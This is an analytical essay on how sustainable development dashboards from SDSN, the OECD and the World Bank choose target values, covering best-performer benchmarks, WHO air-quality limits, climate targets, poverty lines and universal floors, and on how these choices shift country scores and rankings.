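SDSN's *Media Roundup for the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) gives 23 June 2026 as the release date of the latest edition. Finland ranks first, followed by Sweden with 86.3 and Denmark with 85.7. The United States is 45th with 75.3, China 49th with 74.7 and India 94th with 68.3. The three leading countries still face significant challenges on several goals, including responsible consumption, climate action, and life in the sea and on land. Fuller and colleagues attribute this partly to these countries' unsustainable consumption at home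 and the harm they cause abroad, for example through trade.

At current rates, the world will not achieve any of the 17 goals by 2030, and only 16.5 per cent of the targets are on track. These "targets" are SDSN's own indicators, measured against the green thresholds, not the 169 SDG targets that governments wrote. The result is more discouraging because some of the thresholds are lenient.

The five indicators closest to being on track are mobile broadband, births to teenage mothers, new HIV infections, internet use and access to electricity. Obesity, press freedom, corruption and the length of administrative proceedings are among those furthest off. Fuller and colleagues also name cities, life in the sea, life on land, and peace and justice as the goals where the world has major problems and has stagnated since 2015.

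Scores from different editions are not comparable because SDSN changes some indicators every year. So the 2026 edition includes, for the first time, rankings for earlier years recalculated with the current indicators and thresholds. In these rankings, China has climbed from 63rd place in 2015 to 49th and India has gained 18 places, while the United States has fallen from 40th to 45th.

SDSN measures progress over time with a smaller index that has one indicator for each goal and covers 146 countries. The indicator for gender equality is women's seats in parliament, and the one for peace, justice and strong institutions is the Corruption Perceptions Index. Among the G20 and other large countries, Ethiopia has gained the most since 2015, with 9.7 points, followed by India with 9.6. Fuller and colleagues found that the rapid gains came mostly from social and economic indicators rather than environmental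 ones.

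## Is the best existing performer a sound target?

In 2019 the OECD took 36 of its 109 target values from its leading members, and in 2018 SDSN took 44 per cent of its targets from the top performers. Many scores on both dashboards therefore depend on the assumption that countries should aim for what the best ones already do.

There is a decent case for using the best existing performer as the target. Some country has already reached that level, so it is possible, which is not true of everything in the goals. *On the rate of development progress* (2015), published on the Australian National University's Devpolicy blog some months before governments adopted the Agenda, objects to targets of zero. No country has ever reduced violence between people to zero, and the world had no prospect of being free of war by 2030. One can defend such targets as norms, which express what people deserve and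 don't have to be feasible. Devpolicy replies that it is then unclear why anyone should put so much effort into measuring progress towards them. Best-performer targets avoid this problem. SDSN's target value for homicide in 2018 was 0.3 per 100,000 people, which was also the lowest rate in its data.

Statisticians can also set a best-performer target with only data and a rule, without waiting for experts to agree. Experts often disagree, as SDSN found when it asked them over several rounds of consultation whether some goals should count for more than others.

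Finally, using the leaders' level as the target can reward progress beyond a modest SDG target, as it does for child deaths and newborn deaths. For newborn deaths, Lafortune and colleagues list a target value of 1.1 per 1,000 live births and a lower bound of 39.7. A country at 12, the SDG target governments agreed on, scores 72 and can still earn another 28 points. On the OECD's dashboard, the same country is at distance 0 and cannot improve its result.

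The OECD reports that its members' median distance to target is 0.6 standard deviations for target values from the Agenda, 0.9 for those from other agreements and experts, and 1.1 for those from the leading members. It concludes that the last two groups are generally more ambitious than what governments wrote. For the best-performer targets, this is not much of a finding, because setting a target at the 90th percentile produces roughly that distance by itself. If an indicator follows a bell curve, the middle country is always 1.28 standard deviations below the 90th percentile, whatever the indicator measures.

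### Leaders who fall short

A country that matches the best performers gets full marks even if they are doing badly. In 2018 SDSN's target value for daily smoking, an indicator it used only for OECD members, was 10.1 per cent of adults. A country where one adult in ten smoked every day therefore scored 100. SDSN calls its target values "technical optimums", which is hard to defend for smoking.

A country can also lead for a bad reason. The target value for obesity was 2.8 per cent of adults, close to the lowest rate in the data (2.1 per cent). Lafortune and colleagues report a correlation of −0.53 between obesity and undernourishment, meaning that countries with less obesity tended to have more hunger. Some of the countries with the lowest obesity rates may be there because people can't afford enough food, which would make them poor models for other countries.

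The usual reply is that both bodies use the best performers as a target only when they have nothing better. SDSN, for instance, sets its target value for carbon dioxide at zero, based on climate science, rather than at the level of the lowest emitters. But where nobody has worked out a better standard, the best performers may still be falling short, and there is no way to tell by how much.

A stronger reply is to check what happens in the leading countries. SDSN's threshold for the Palma ratio, the income share of the richest tenth of people divided by that of the poorest 40 per cent, is 1. Fuller and colleagues justify it with a 2014 article by Michael Doyle and Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote that only a few countries reach this level and that the Scandinavian ones among them don't seem to suffer the harms of extreme inequality. The second point matters more, because it gives a reason to think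 that 1 is enough. There is no such reason for smoking, since a country where a tenth of adults smoke every day still has plenty of lung cancer.

### Results that other countries can't copy

The 2018 SDG Index also scored countries on the average mark of their three best universities in the Times Higher Education ranking, counting 0 for a country with no ranked university. The target value was 91 out of 100, and the average over all 193 countries was 15.8. A country of 300,000 people is unlikely ever to have three of the world's leading universities, however good its education policy.

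Cereal yield has a similar problem, because it depends on soil and rainfall as well as on farming. SDSN found a good solution. In 2018 Lafortune and colleagues listed yield gaps among the data they wished they had. By 2026 SDSN had an indicator for them, the share of the potential yield that a country's farmers achieve, with a threshold of 75 per cent. This measures each country against what its own land could produce. However, the target now depends on experts, because somebody has to estimate the potential yield and the 75 per cent comes from agronomists.

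Time is a harder obstacle than climate, because one country having reached a level doesn't mean others can reach it by 2030. In the World Bank paper *A New Framework for Measuring Progress*, Mahler (2026) estimates that going from the worst outcomes on record to some of the best easily takes 75 years, even for a country that moves as fast as Singapore or South Korea have since the 1950s. In *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues (2026) identify 54 countries that, at their current pace, are more than a century away from the standards associated with becoming a developed country. So the feasibility argument is weaker than it looks, at least for poor countries and for any target with a deadline.

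Some of the UN's regional commissions deal with this by basing targets on how fast the leaders improved instead of the level they reached. They find the region's best performers on an indicator, calculate the average rate at which these "champions" have improved, and project where the whole region would be in 2030 at that rate. The UN Statistics Division sees many merits in this method for a region but doesn't use it for the world, because many indicators lack the data and countries differ far more worldwide than within a region, so the champions' rate might be unrealistic for everyone else.

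### Which countries count as peers

The UN Statistics Division's objection points to a choice in every best-performer target, which countries the leaders have to beat. In an invented example that shows how much this choice can matter, ten countries have values of 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 on an indicator where higher is better.

Under SDSN's rule the target value is the average of the top five, which is 86. Let the lower bound be 30, the lowest value, instead of the 2.5th percentile. The country at 60 then scores

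100 × (60 − 30) / (86 − 30) = 53.6

Using the top three performers instead of the top five would make the target value 88 and the score 51.7. The number of top performers used makes little difference here.

Under the OECD's rule, the target is the 90th percentile, 88.2, and the standard deviation of the ten values is 20.7. The country at 60 is therefore (88.2 − 60) / 20.7 = 1.36 units from the target, which is medium blue in the OECD's colours. If the five weaker countries formed their own organisation and applied the same rule, their 90th percentile would be 66 and their standard deviation 14.1. The country at 60 would then be only 0.42 units from the target and would turn light blue, the colour for countries close to the target, even though its value had not changed.

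In this example the OECD's target value is higher than SDSN's, because five countries are half of a group of ten. In reality SDSN's tends to be higher. The OECD's value for its 36 members lies midway between the fourth and fifth best. SDSN averages the five best of all 193 UN members, which include those 36, so its target can never be easier than the OECD's for the same indicator and year.

An average of the top five countries is more easily skewed by one outlier, though. The highest cereal yield in SDSN's 2018 data was 24.7 tonnes per hectare, while the target was 8.6. If the top five had included that country, the other four would have averaged only 4.6 tonnes, not far above the world average of 3.5. So SDSN must have left it out or used other data. Either choice was surely sensible, but it shows that someone has to decide which countries count as leaders even when the rule looks mechanical.

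No choice of peer group is neutral. Countries in a narrow group are more likely to be able to copy their leaders, but a narrow group can also give a weak region an easy target. The narrow group is probably better for a finance minister who wants to know what similar countries achieve, but a reader needs the wide one to see whether a whole region is behind.

### When every country declines

Suppose all ten countries lose 20 points, so the country that was at 60 is now at 40. Its new score depends on whether the statisticians recalculate the target value from the new data or keep it fixed.

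| | Before the fall | After, updated | After, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's value | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Average of the top five | 86 | 66 | 86 |
| Lower bound | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| **Score under SDSN's rule** | **53.6** | **53.6** | **17.9** |
| 90th percentile | 88.2 | 68.2 | 88.2 |
| Standard deviation | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| **Distance under the OECD's rule** | **1.36** | **1.36** | **2.33** |

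With updated values, neither dashboard's scores change if every value shifts by the same amount. Both formulas divide one gap between values by another, or by their spread, so the shift cancels out. The scores also stay the same if every country loses a quarter of its value, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same proportion.

The problem gets worse if the leaders fall furthest. If the five leading countries lose 30 points and the other five lose 10, the country at 60 drops to 50. But the average of the top five drops to 57.6 and the lower bound to 20, so the country's updated score rises from 53.6 to 79.8. Its updated distance under the OECD's rule shrinks from 1.36 to 0.77, and its government could truthfully announce its best result ever in a year when its own performance got worse.

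Declines in every country at once are rare, but general slowdowns are not. Mahler and Wadhwa (2026), in *Tracking Progress in Global Development*, find that development is now at its slowest pace in 75 years, judging by six indicators that include life expectancy, poverty and women's political empowerment. Of 20 more indicators with shorter records, only three were speeding up: university-level enrolment, mobile subscriptions and internet use. They estimate that without the slowdown of the past decade, 150 million fewer people would be extremely poor. A best-performer target that is regularly updated would hide part of such a slowdown, because the target advances more slowly when the leading countries do.

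Both bodies avoid the worst of this by fixing the target value. The OECD froze its best-performer targets at 2010 levels. SDSN's position is a little less clear. In 2018 Lafortune and colleagues listed "invariant" targets among the basic assumptions of the Index, and the following year's audit confirmed that the bounds do not change, apart from exceptions such as tuberculosis. However, SDSN's 2026 account of its method does not state that the bounds are fixed.

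The few thresholds we can compare suggest that SDSN changes them sparingly. Fuller and colleagues explain some of the 2026 thresholds, and those for freshwater use and the Palma ratio match the green thresholds of 2018. The threshold for carbon prices fell from 70 euros a tonne to 60, but SDSN had also changed the indicator's definition. The threshold for yield gaps is new. This comparison doesn't show whether the values that score 100 have stayed the same.

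However, SDSN recalculates earlier years with the current thresholds, so a decline in most countries would still show even if the bounds were new. Suppose SDSN reset the bounds to 10 and 66 after the 20-point fall and applied them to both years. The country that went from 60 to 40 would score 89.3 for the earlier year and 53.6 for the later one. It would lose 35.7 points, the same as with the old bounds.

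The leaders' scores, however, would not show the decline. The country that fell from 90 to 70 is above 66 in both years, so it scores 100 twice, as do the two that were at 88 and 86. With the old bounds, the weakest country's decline is hidden instead, because it falls from 30 to 10 and scores 0 both times. The OECD's distances have no floor, so the same country's distance grows from 2.81 to 3.78 units. For an indicator that might fall everywhere, it would be safest to keep the old upper bound and set the lower bound well below any current value.

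### Which year's leaders?

A fixed best-performer target is a level from a past date, and the choice of date needs its own justification. The country at 40 scores 17.9 if the target is taken from the leaders before the fall and 53.6 if it is taken from the leaders after it, though both targets correctly apply the rule "average of the top five".

The OECD doesn't explain in its account of the method why it chose 2010. Many rich economies were still recovering from the financial crisis that year, so the leaders were probably doing worse than a few years earlier on anything that rises and falls with the economy, which makes the target less demanding. 2015 is easier to justify, because governments adopted the Agenda that year and presumably meant to improve on conditions at the time. The OECD did use 2015 for unsentenced prisoners in its 2022 edition. But for something that had already been declining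 for a decade by then, the last year before the decline would be a better choice, provided people can agree on when it began.

The target could instead be the best level the leaders have ever reached. This removes the argument about dates but makes the target depend on lucky years and measurement errors.

Fixed target values also become outdated when performance improves. If the ten countries gained 10 points instead of losing 20, the five leaders would all be above 86 and score 100, so the Index would no longer show any difference between them. Statisticians would then have a good reason to raise the target value, but they should also publish earlier years' scores on the new scale, as SDSN now does.

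### Targets from the pace of past progress

A dashboard can also judge countries by how fast they improve, without using the leaders' level as a target. The UN Statistics Division judges progress by rate for indicators with no numerical target for 2030, counting an indicator as on track if its world value improves by at least 2 per cent a year. Using the same rate for every subject is simple but rather arbitrary. A value that starts at 10 and grows by 2 per cent a year reaches 13.5 after fifteen years, and whether that is impressive depends on what it measures.

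Economists at the World Bank base the expected pace of progress on history instead. They first note that the usual measures of progress give conflicting answers. In India, the share of people who defecate in the open fell from 33 to 20 per cent in the first five years of a national campaign that built over 100 million toilets. Mahler points out that this is a drop of 13 percentage points or of 40 per cent, and that the choice of measure may change how India compares with another country. Despite this great success, India had still missed the SDG target of zero by 2024, when the share was about 7 per cent.

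The World Bank's method compares each country with others that were once at the same stage. For each indicator, the economists model the typical path of development and calculate how long countries have usually taken to get from one level to another. Mahler and Wadhwa give the example of a fall in poverty from 20 to 15 per cent. If this typically takes ten years, a country that does it in five has a speed of 2, one that takes ten has a speed of 1, and one that takes twenty has a speed of a half.

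A country can set a target by running the calculation in reverse, choosing a pace and a year and working out the level it would reach. The World Bank's *How should countries set realistic and ambitious development targets?* uses the example of Nepal setting a target for deaths before the age of five in 2050. Its government could choose the typical pace, Nepal's own past pace, or the pace of a benchmark such as the best performer in the region.

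Invented figures show how far apart the answers can be. Say a country has 28 deaths per 1,000 births in 2026, and that countries have typically taken twelve years to get from 28 to 20, twelve more to reach 14, twelve more to reach 10 and twelve more to reach 7. In the 24 years to 2050, the country would reach 14 at the typical pace. At half that pace it would make twelve years' worth of progress and reach 20, and at double the pace it would make 48 years' worth and reach 7. Somebody could defend any of these targets, and the government can see how its pace would have to compare with the typical one to meet each.

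This handles the problem of time well, because the target depends on where a country starts. It also shows a general slowdown, as long as the typical path is based on data from a long period. If the economists kept adding recent slow years and dropping old fast ones, the typical pace would fall, and countries would again look fine even as they all slowed down.

The method does not settle whether the resulting level is good enough. The World Bank concedes that past paths are often the wrong guide, since technology may speed up progress and climate change may slow it. Where the typical path is too modest, the Bank suggests following a historical best performer, such as India for a global target on deaths of young children. This again makes the best performer the standard, but for its speed of progress rather than its level. The method also leaves each government a good deal of room. Mahler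 allows that countries with heavy debts or a conflict may prefer their own slower pace, which is humane, but it brings back the problem that a country can do well by aiming low.

The method needs long records from many countries, so it can't be used for anything as new as human influence over AI-run systems. It also works poorly for indicators that jump from year to year, such as deaths in natural disasters, and it is less certain at high levels of development, which few countries have reached. It doesn't work at all where countries have not historically made progress, as with forest cover. For those indicators, the World Bank's economists score a country from 0 to 100 by the percentage of past experiences it is outperforming. If most of those experiences are losses, a country can score 80 while its forests shrink.

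## When can experts or a universal floor supply the target value?

To judge whether matching the best performers is enough, a dashboard needs a standard that doesn't come from countries' own results. Experts can provide one if they know how much harm a given level causes. A universal floor is instead based on the moral view that nobody should have to go without certain things.

### The WHO limit for fine particles

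An expert threshold deserves trust when researchers know how harm rises with the measured quantity, an identifiable body is responsible for the number, and that body has a known procedure for changing it. Few thresholds meet these conditions better than the World Health Organization's (WHO) limit for PM2.5, fine particles in the air that are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre wide and get deep into the lungs. The WHO set this limit at 10 micrograms per cubic metre in 2005, and the OECD used that figure as a target value in 2019. The WHO halved the limit to 5 in September 2021.

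For the new WHO guidelines (WHO, 2021), reviewers combined 25 studies of long-term exposure and found that deaths from causes other than accidents rise by about 8 per cent for every extra 10 micrograms. To find the lowest exposure with good evidence behind it, the WHO took from each study the level that 5 per cent of participants were below. The five lowest of these levels were 3.0, 3.2, 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7 micrograms, which average 4.2, and the WHO concluded that the limit should be no higher than 5.

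One of those five studies found no effect on deaths, and another found none below 8 micrograms. The WHO therefore replaced both with the next two studies, repeated the calculation and got 4.9, which still supports a limit of 5. It also added studies published up to the summer of 2020, and the 8 per cent figure did not change. Outsiders can check and dispute each of these steps.

All five studies with the lowest exposures date from 2014 or later, so the WHO could not have used them in 2005. But new evidence only partly explains the change, because the guideline group also decided that any increase in deaths matters. The WHO estimates that a population breathing 10 micrograms would have 104 deaths for every 100 it would have at 5 micrograms. Somebody could accept those four extra deaths in exchange for cheap heating and transport, and health studies could not show that this choice was wrong.

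The WHO's limit of 5 micrograms is not a safe level either. In a large analysis that the WHO cites, the risk of death rises in nearly a straight line from 2.4 micrograms to 80, with no jump at 5 or anywhere else. The limit is roughly where the evidence runs out, so the WHO may have to lower it again if researchers study enough people in even cleaner places.

### What a new limit does to scores

Suppose the standard deviation among OECD countries is 4 micrograms (an invented figure) and air quality stays the same. A country at 12 micrograms is (12 − 10) / 4 = 0.5 units from the old limit and (12 − 5) / 4 = 1.75 units from the new one, so it goes from medium blue to dark blue. A country at 8 micrograms goes from zero distance to 0.75 units.

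Changing the target value affects the SDG Index score less because the index's scale extends to the most polluted countries. With an invented lower bound of 65 micrograms, the country at 12 scores 96 if the target value is 10 and 88 if it is 5.

SDSN's *Annual mean concentration of PM2.5* (2026) sets the target value at 6.3 micrograms per cubic metre, the average of the best performers, instead of using either limit. A country can therefore score 100 with air dirtier than the WHO recommends. This is odd, because SDSN prefers science-based targets to averages of the best performers. The reason may be that SDSN's rule covers only science-based targets that countries must achieve by some date, and the WHO's limit has no date. The difference is small in practice, since on the WHO's figures deaths would be about 1 per cent higher at 6.3 micrograms than at 5.

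Governments don't have to adopt the new limit either. Defra's *WHO updates guideline levels for air pollutants* (2021), a note from the British environment ministry, calls the WHO's levels advisory. Istat's *SDGs Report 2026* (2026), from Italy's national statistical institute, still counts the provincial capitals where the yearly average is above 10 micrograms. This keeps the Italian series comparable over time, but the count leaves out a city at 9 micrograms, which is above the WHO's 2021 limit.

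The WHO kept 10 micrograms as the last of four interim targets for places with heavy pollution. A dashboard could likewise use 10 as the green threshold and 5 as the value that scores 100. It could also recalculate earlier years whenever the WHO changes either number, as SDSN does.

### Climate targets and the Paris Agreement

Governments did agree on climate targets in the SDGs, but later science and diplomacy have made them outdated. The OECD points out that the Paris Agreement, the treaty on limiting global warming, came into force more than a year after the SDGs were agreed, and that the 2030 Agenda is less ambitious than the treaty. Because the OECD follows the Agenda's wording wherever it can, it measures its members against the weaker commitment.

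This makes countries look better than they are. In 2022 OECD members were on average closer to most environmental targets than to targets in other areas. The OECD said this was mainly because the damage is only starting to show, and in some cases because of unambitious targets and missing data. It also reported that its members' emissions were hardly falling and that all members still supported fossil fuel production and use.

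SDSN's target value of zero for carbon dioxide is stricter. It is based on science that requires the world's total emissions to reach zero by 2050, but that science doesn't determine how countries should share whatever may still be emitted. SDSN avoids that argument by setting the target at zero, which makes every country's share zero.

The indicator in SDSN's *CO₂ emissions from fossil fuel combustion and cement production* (2026) leaves out fuel for international flights and shipping, so a country could score 100 even if international flights from its airports still emitted carbon dioxide. The indicator also gives no credit for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which a country could use to offset its last emissions under a "net-zero" target.

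The target's due date matters too. A country that emitted 8 tonnes per person in 2020 and cut steadily to zero by 2050 would still emit 5.3 tonnes in 2030. It would be doing what the science requires but would score well below 100. For a target due after 2030, the trend should count for more than the distance. SDSN's trend arrows don't solve this because they show whether a country is on track to reach the green threshold by 2030.

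Still, zero is the better target value for measuring how far a country is from stopping its contribution to warming, while the OECD's approach is better for checking whether governments are keeping their 2015 promises. A reader who uses the OECD's approach to judge how close a country is to stopping its contribution will be too optimistic.

### What "leave no one behind" means

In paragraph 4 of the 2030 Agenda, governments pledged that no one would be left behind and that they would try to reach the furthest behind first. The UN's guidance on the pledge stresses the second part, so governments should find out who is worst off and help them first. *Investments to end poverty 2018* (2018), a report by the poverty-data organisation Development Initiatives, concludes that one has to look beyond averages to see who is left behind.

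SDSN reads the pledge as universal access or zero deprivation. One advantage of this over a best-performer target is that there is a reason behind it. If 90 per cent of people in a country have clean water and only 60 per cent do in neighbouring countries, the country leads its region, but a tenth of its people still lack clean water. They should be counted because everybody has a right to clean water, regardless of how many people have it in neighbouring countries.

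The other advantage is that the target value does not change when countries decline together. In the earlier example, ten countries all lose 20 points. If the target value is set at 100 and the lower bound stays at 30, the country that falls from 60 to 40 sees its score drop from 42.9 to 14.3. However, the lower bound can still change. If the statisticians recalculate it as 10, the country scores 33.3, and more than half of the fall disappears from its score.

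### The missing 5 per cent

Suppose 95 per cent of people in each of two countries have electricity. In one, the other 5 per cent are scattered households waiting for a repair. In the other country, they are an ethnic minority in the mountains whom the electricity company has never served. SDSN's formula gives both countries the same score for electricity access, though the second is leaving someone behind.

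The formula can reward a government for helping people in the wrong order. Suppose connecting a house costs $500 at the edge of a city and $5,000 in the mountains. With $10 million, the government can connect 20,000 houses near the city or 2,000 in the mountains, so it gains ten times as many points by connecting the houses near the city first. As long as coverage is below 100 per cent, a minister who wants a better score has a reason to do the opposite of what the UN guidance recommends. Scoring each country by its worst-served group would remove that reason.

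Such a score needs figures for each group. Governments recognised this in target 17.18, where they promised to help developing countries produce data broken down by income, gender, age, race, ethnicity, migratory status, disability and location. OECD members were on average only 0.09 units from this target in 2022. In the report that gives this figure, the OECD lists the lack of detailed data among the gaps that greatly affect its assessment. It warns that it is risky to draw conclusions about good policies from figures that miss important parts of the population.

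Some of the missing people live with people who have enough. In 2016 a commission of economists asked the World Bank to report how many women live in poverty. The Bank replied in *Monitoring Global Poverty* (2016) that most surveys record what a whole household consumes. To count poor women, it would have to assume that families share everything equally, which would distort the result too much for it to be useful. If a husband eats well and his wife doesn't, the Bank's figures put both on the same side of the poverty line.

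### Coverage without quality

In target 4.2, governments promised all girls and boys access to "quality" early childhood development, care and pre-primary education. OECD members are on average 0.24 units from the target, which the OECD classes as achieved or on track. But the available data cover only how many children take part in organised learning. A child who spends the day in an overcrowded room with one untrained adult counts as much as a child in an excellent nursery. The OECD gives this target as an example of how a single indicator can lead to wrong conclusions. It also worries that figures for mobile network connections may mask large gaps in internet access.

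Adding a second measure can make a large difference to a country's score, as it does in health care. Most OECD countries have universal health coverage, so they would look close to target 3.8 on coverage alone. But the target also includes protection from financial risk, and many households can't afford the care they formally have access to. The average distance to the target is 1.79 units, among the largest the OECD found.

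Human review of decisions in an AI-run benefits office would have the same weakness. Coverage would be 100 per cent if every refused claimant used their right to a human reviewer, even if each reviewer had only two minutes per case and nearly always confirmed what the AI proposed.

A floor works best for things that a person either has or lacks, such as a birth certificate, a vaccination or an electricity connection. Most of what people care about, including health, safety and income, comes in degrees, and there is no top value of income that everyone should reach. To apply a floor to these, someone first has to draw a line and count the people below it, so the floor is only as good as the choice of line.

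### A target of zero and a moving poverty line

Extreme poverty is the clearest case, because the target value has stayed at zero while the poverty line has moved several times. The World Bank introduced the international line in 1990 at about $1 a day, after the researchers who proposed it found that the national poverty lines of six very poor countries were close to that amount. When governments wrote the goals in 2015, the line was $1.25, and they put that figure into target 1.1. The Bank raised the line to $1.90 that same year, to $2.15 in 2022 and to $3.00 in June 2025.

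The World Bank's 2022 increase in the poverty line mostly reflected a switch from 2011 to 2017 prices, according to Our World in Data's *From $1.90 to $2.15 a day*. The 2025 increase, to $3.00, was larger than inflation alone would have produced. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that prices in the United States, the reference country, had risen by about 11 per cent, which would have taken the line to $2.38. At $2.38, roughly 540 million people would have counted as extremely poor in 2024, compared with 817 million at $3.00. The count rose even though the Bank, in the same update, raised its estimate of what the poorest tenth of the world can buy by 16 per cent.

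The rest of the increase came from the way the Bank chooses the line. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), its economists converted the latest national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries to a common currency and took the median. This was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04 a day, which they rounded to $3.00. The 23 lines range from about $1.50 to $5 a day, so the median is only a rough guide to how poor countries define poverty.

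Several of these countries, mostly in West Africa, had recently improved their household surveys, which now record more of what people consume, so their statisticians raised the national lines. The World Bank therefore insists that the higher line reflects better measurement of basic needs, not a more generous idea of what it means to escape poverty. This is reasonable for the countries with new surveys. It is harder to accept for a country that still uses an old survey, because its undercounted consumption is compared with a line based on a full count.

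The commission that advised the Bank in 2016, chaired by the economist Anthony Atkinson, foresaw some of this trouble. It recommended keeping the price comparisons between countries at their 2011 values until 2030 and adjusting the poverty line only for inflation within each country. The Bank agreed, but reserved the right to use new price comparisons if the method behind them had become stable. It has since updated the line twice. In The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025), the poverty researcher Michailis Moatsos shows how the updates changed the Bank's estimate of extreme poverty in India in 2011. The estimate was 22.8 per cent with the 2011 prices, 16.2 per cent with the 2017 prices and 27.1 per cent with the 2021 prices.

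Like the WHO, the Bank is an identifiable body with a published procedure, but its poverty line lacks a known relation to harm. The WHO can estimate how many more people die at 10 micrograms than at 5, but Moatsos argues that nobody has shown that any single dollar amount buys a comparable standard of living everywhere. The commission suggested calculating the cost of basic needs as a supplementary measure. The Bank declined, saying that it would be "paternalistic and disrespectful" to question how the poorest countries define poverty. That would be a good argument for using each country's own line, which the Bank does recommend for judging a single country, but it is a weaker argument for applying Burkina Faso's line to Uganda, whose own line is about half as high.

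The dashboards' poverty scores depend on where the poverty line is set. SDSN's *Poverty headcount ratio at $2.15/day* (2024) and *Poverty headcount ratio at $3.00/day* (2026) both have a target value of zero and the label "SDG Target", but the later target is harder for governments to meet. The OECD's members are at distance 0.00 from the target on extreme poverty, yet about one in eight of their residents is poor by another common definition, having an income below half of the country's median. In Britain the poverty threshold is close to $30 a day, and 80 per cent of the world's people live on less than that.

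The world will miss the target even with the poverty line as low as $3.00 a day. SDG Action estimates that 826 million people, a tenth of the world's population, are extremely poor in 2026, and the World Bank expects the share to be about 9 per cent in 2030. The next round of price comparisons is due in 2027, so the line may well move again before 2030.

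## How much do scores and rankings depend on these choices?

The OECD's median distances rise from 0.6 for targets written into the goals to 1.1 for targets based on the best performers. This difference can't be attributed to the choice of target alone, because each kind of target is used for a different set of indicators. The medians therefore reflect both how strict the targets are and how well rich countries do on particular subjects. If governments had written a numerical target for confidence in the courts into the goals, for example, the 0.6 might well be higher.

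A fair test would score the same indicator against two target values, such as the OECD's and SDSN's for newborn deaths. Nobody seems to have tested a full dashboard this way, but several researchers have compared whole methods on the same countries.

### The same countries under different methods

*Measuring sustainable development goals performance* (Miola and Schiltz, 2019) ranked the 28 countries then in the European Union (EU) in five ways for each goal. All the rankings except the SDG Index use indicators from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

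| Ranking | Method | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| SDG Index | SDSN's own data and scores | 88 |
| Simple mean | Rescale between the worst and best EU country, then average | 145 |
| Progress | Extend each country's past trend to 2030, then rescale and average | 145 |
| Simple mean, reduced set | As the simple mean, but only indicators with a known target value | 85 |
| Distance | The OECD's formula | 85 |

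The scoring method affected rankings less than the choice of indicators did. With the same 85 indicators, the simple mean and the OECD's formula ranked countries almost identically, and the two rankings were exactly the same for the goals on poverty, hunger and cities. For climate action and life on land, however, the simple mean over 145 indicators correlated negatively with the simple mean over 85. Climate action has 11 Eurostat indicators, but Miola and Schiltz could find target values for only three, so the smaller set measured almost a different subject.

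The ranks of Slovakia and Luxembourg changed by 15 to 20 places out of 28, depending on the method and indicators, while those of Italy and Portugal hardly changed. Sweden's rank was stable on gender equality but varied on climate.

Miola and Schiltz write in their abstract that a country's position "depends almost entirely on the chosen method and indicators". This overstates their results, since most of the correlations between rankings were high. Their results also show little about the effect of target values, because no two of the five rankings use different target values for the same indicator. The simple mean uses the best EU country as the top of its scale instead of a target value. On a single indicator, the mean and the OECD's formula can order countries differently only if at least one country has passed the target value.

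According to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2019), Miola and Schiltz conclude that ranking countries doesn't suit the 2030 Agenda and that each state should define its own targets. That fits what governments agreed, but it brings back the problem of governments that set easy targets.

*How Is Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals Measured* (Lafortune, Fuller and colleagues, 2020) compares four reports on the EU, by SDSN, the OECD, Eurostat and the Italian alliance ASviS. It attributes most of the differences to whether a report uses target values set in advance, whether it counts the effects that EU countries have abroad, and whether it fills gaps with unofficial statistics. SDSN and the OECD set target values, Eurostat has them for some indicators, and ASviS instead compares each year with 2010. A country that has cut its waste by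 a tenth since 2010 has therefore improved by ASviS's standard, even if it is still one of the most wasteful in Europe.

A similar split appears within the EU when researchers rank countries by pace instead of level. *Frontrunners and laggards* (2020) reports that the countries usually labelled leaders are making little further progress, while several low scorers in the south and east are moving strongly towards the goals.

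### One country, on track and off track

Pietro Gennari and Marcello D'Orazio, statisticians at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reviewed the competing methods in 2020 and found that the results were often inconsistent or contradictory. Their paper *A note on assessing progress towards the SDG targets* describes how the methods differ. One difference is that SDSN assumes progress adds the same number of points each year, while the FAO and Eurostat assume the same percentage change each year.

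Suppose 20 per cent of a country's people were undernourished in 2015 and 14 per cent in 2020, and the target for 2030 is 2.5 per cent. If the required path is a straight line, the country needed to cut the share by 17.5 percentage points in 15 years, or 1.17 a year. It has managed 1.2 a year, so it is on track. If the required path is a constant percentage cut each year, it needed 13 per cent a year and has managed 6.9, about half the required pace. Continuing the straight line would leave 2 per cent undernourished in 2030, while continuing the percentage cut would leave 6.9 per cent. The second forecast seems more plausible for hunger, because the last few per cent are usually the hardest to reach.

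The 2.5 per cent in this example is the FAO's figure. Governments promised to end hunger, but estimates below 2.5 per cent are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. SDSN sets its target value at zero, so it would give a country at 2.5 per cent a score of 94.

D'Orazio and Gennari object to taking target values from the best performers. They argue that politicians have already set the targets and that statisticians should only assess progress towards them. Where the Agenda gives no number, the FAO and Eurostat report whether an indicator is improving and leave out the distance. This reduces the political choices statisticians make but does not remove them, since the FAO still had to decide that 2.5 per cent counts as zero. It also means readers cannot see how far a country has to go on the many indicators that have no agreed number.

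D'Orazio and Gennari also criticise how the dashboards combine countries. SDSN and the OECD weight regional averages by population, so a few large countries can dominate the result. In the FAO's 2020 report, Eastern Asia had met the hunger target as a region, although two of its five countries were not close to it. D'Orazio and Gennari suggest publishing the share of countries that would have to change category for the region to be at or near the target. For Eastern Asia, that share is 40 per cent.

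Statisticians have to make further decisions when they apply the OECD's formula to other countries. In *How to measure distance to SDG targets anywhere*, Cohen and Shinwell adapt it for use outside the OECD, try it on a few Latin American countries and illustrate the effect of different methodological choices. One unavoidable choice is which group of countries to use for the standard deviation, since dividing by it makes the same gap smaller when the countries in the group differ widely.

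### A target value is also a weight

For a single indicator, changing the upper bound of the scale, the target value, does little more than change the units, like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The scores stretch or squeeze, but a country that was ahead stays ahead, unless both countries have passed the target value and tie at 100.

The trouble starts when statisticians average several indicators. SDSN's scale spreads 100 points evenly between the lower bound, L, and the target value, T, so each extra unit of the indicator adds

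100 / (T − L)

points. T is in the denominator, so a less demanding target value makes every unit worth more points, and the indicator counts for more in the average. Raising the lower bound has the same effect.

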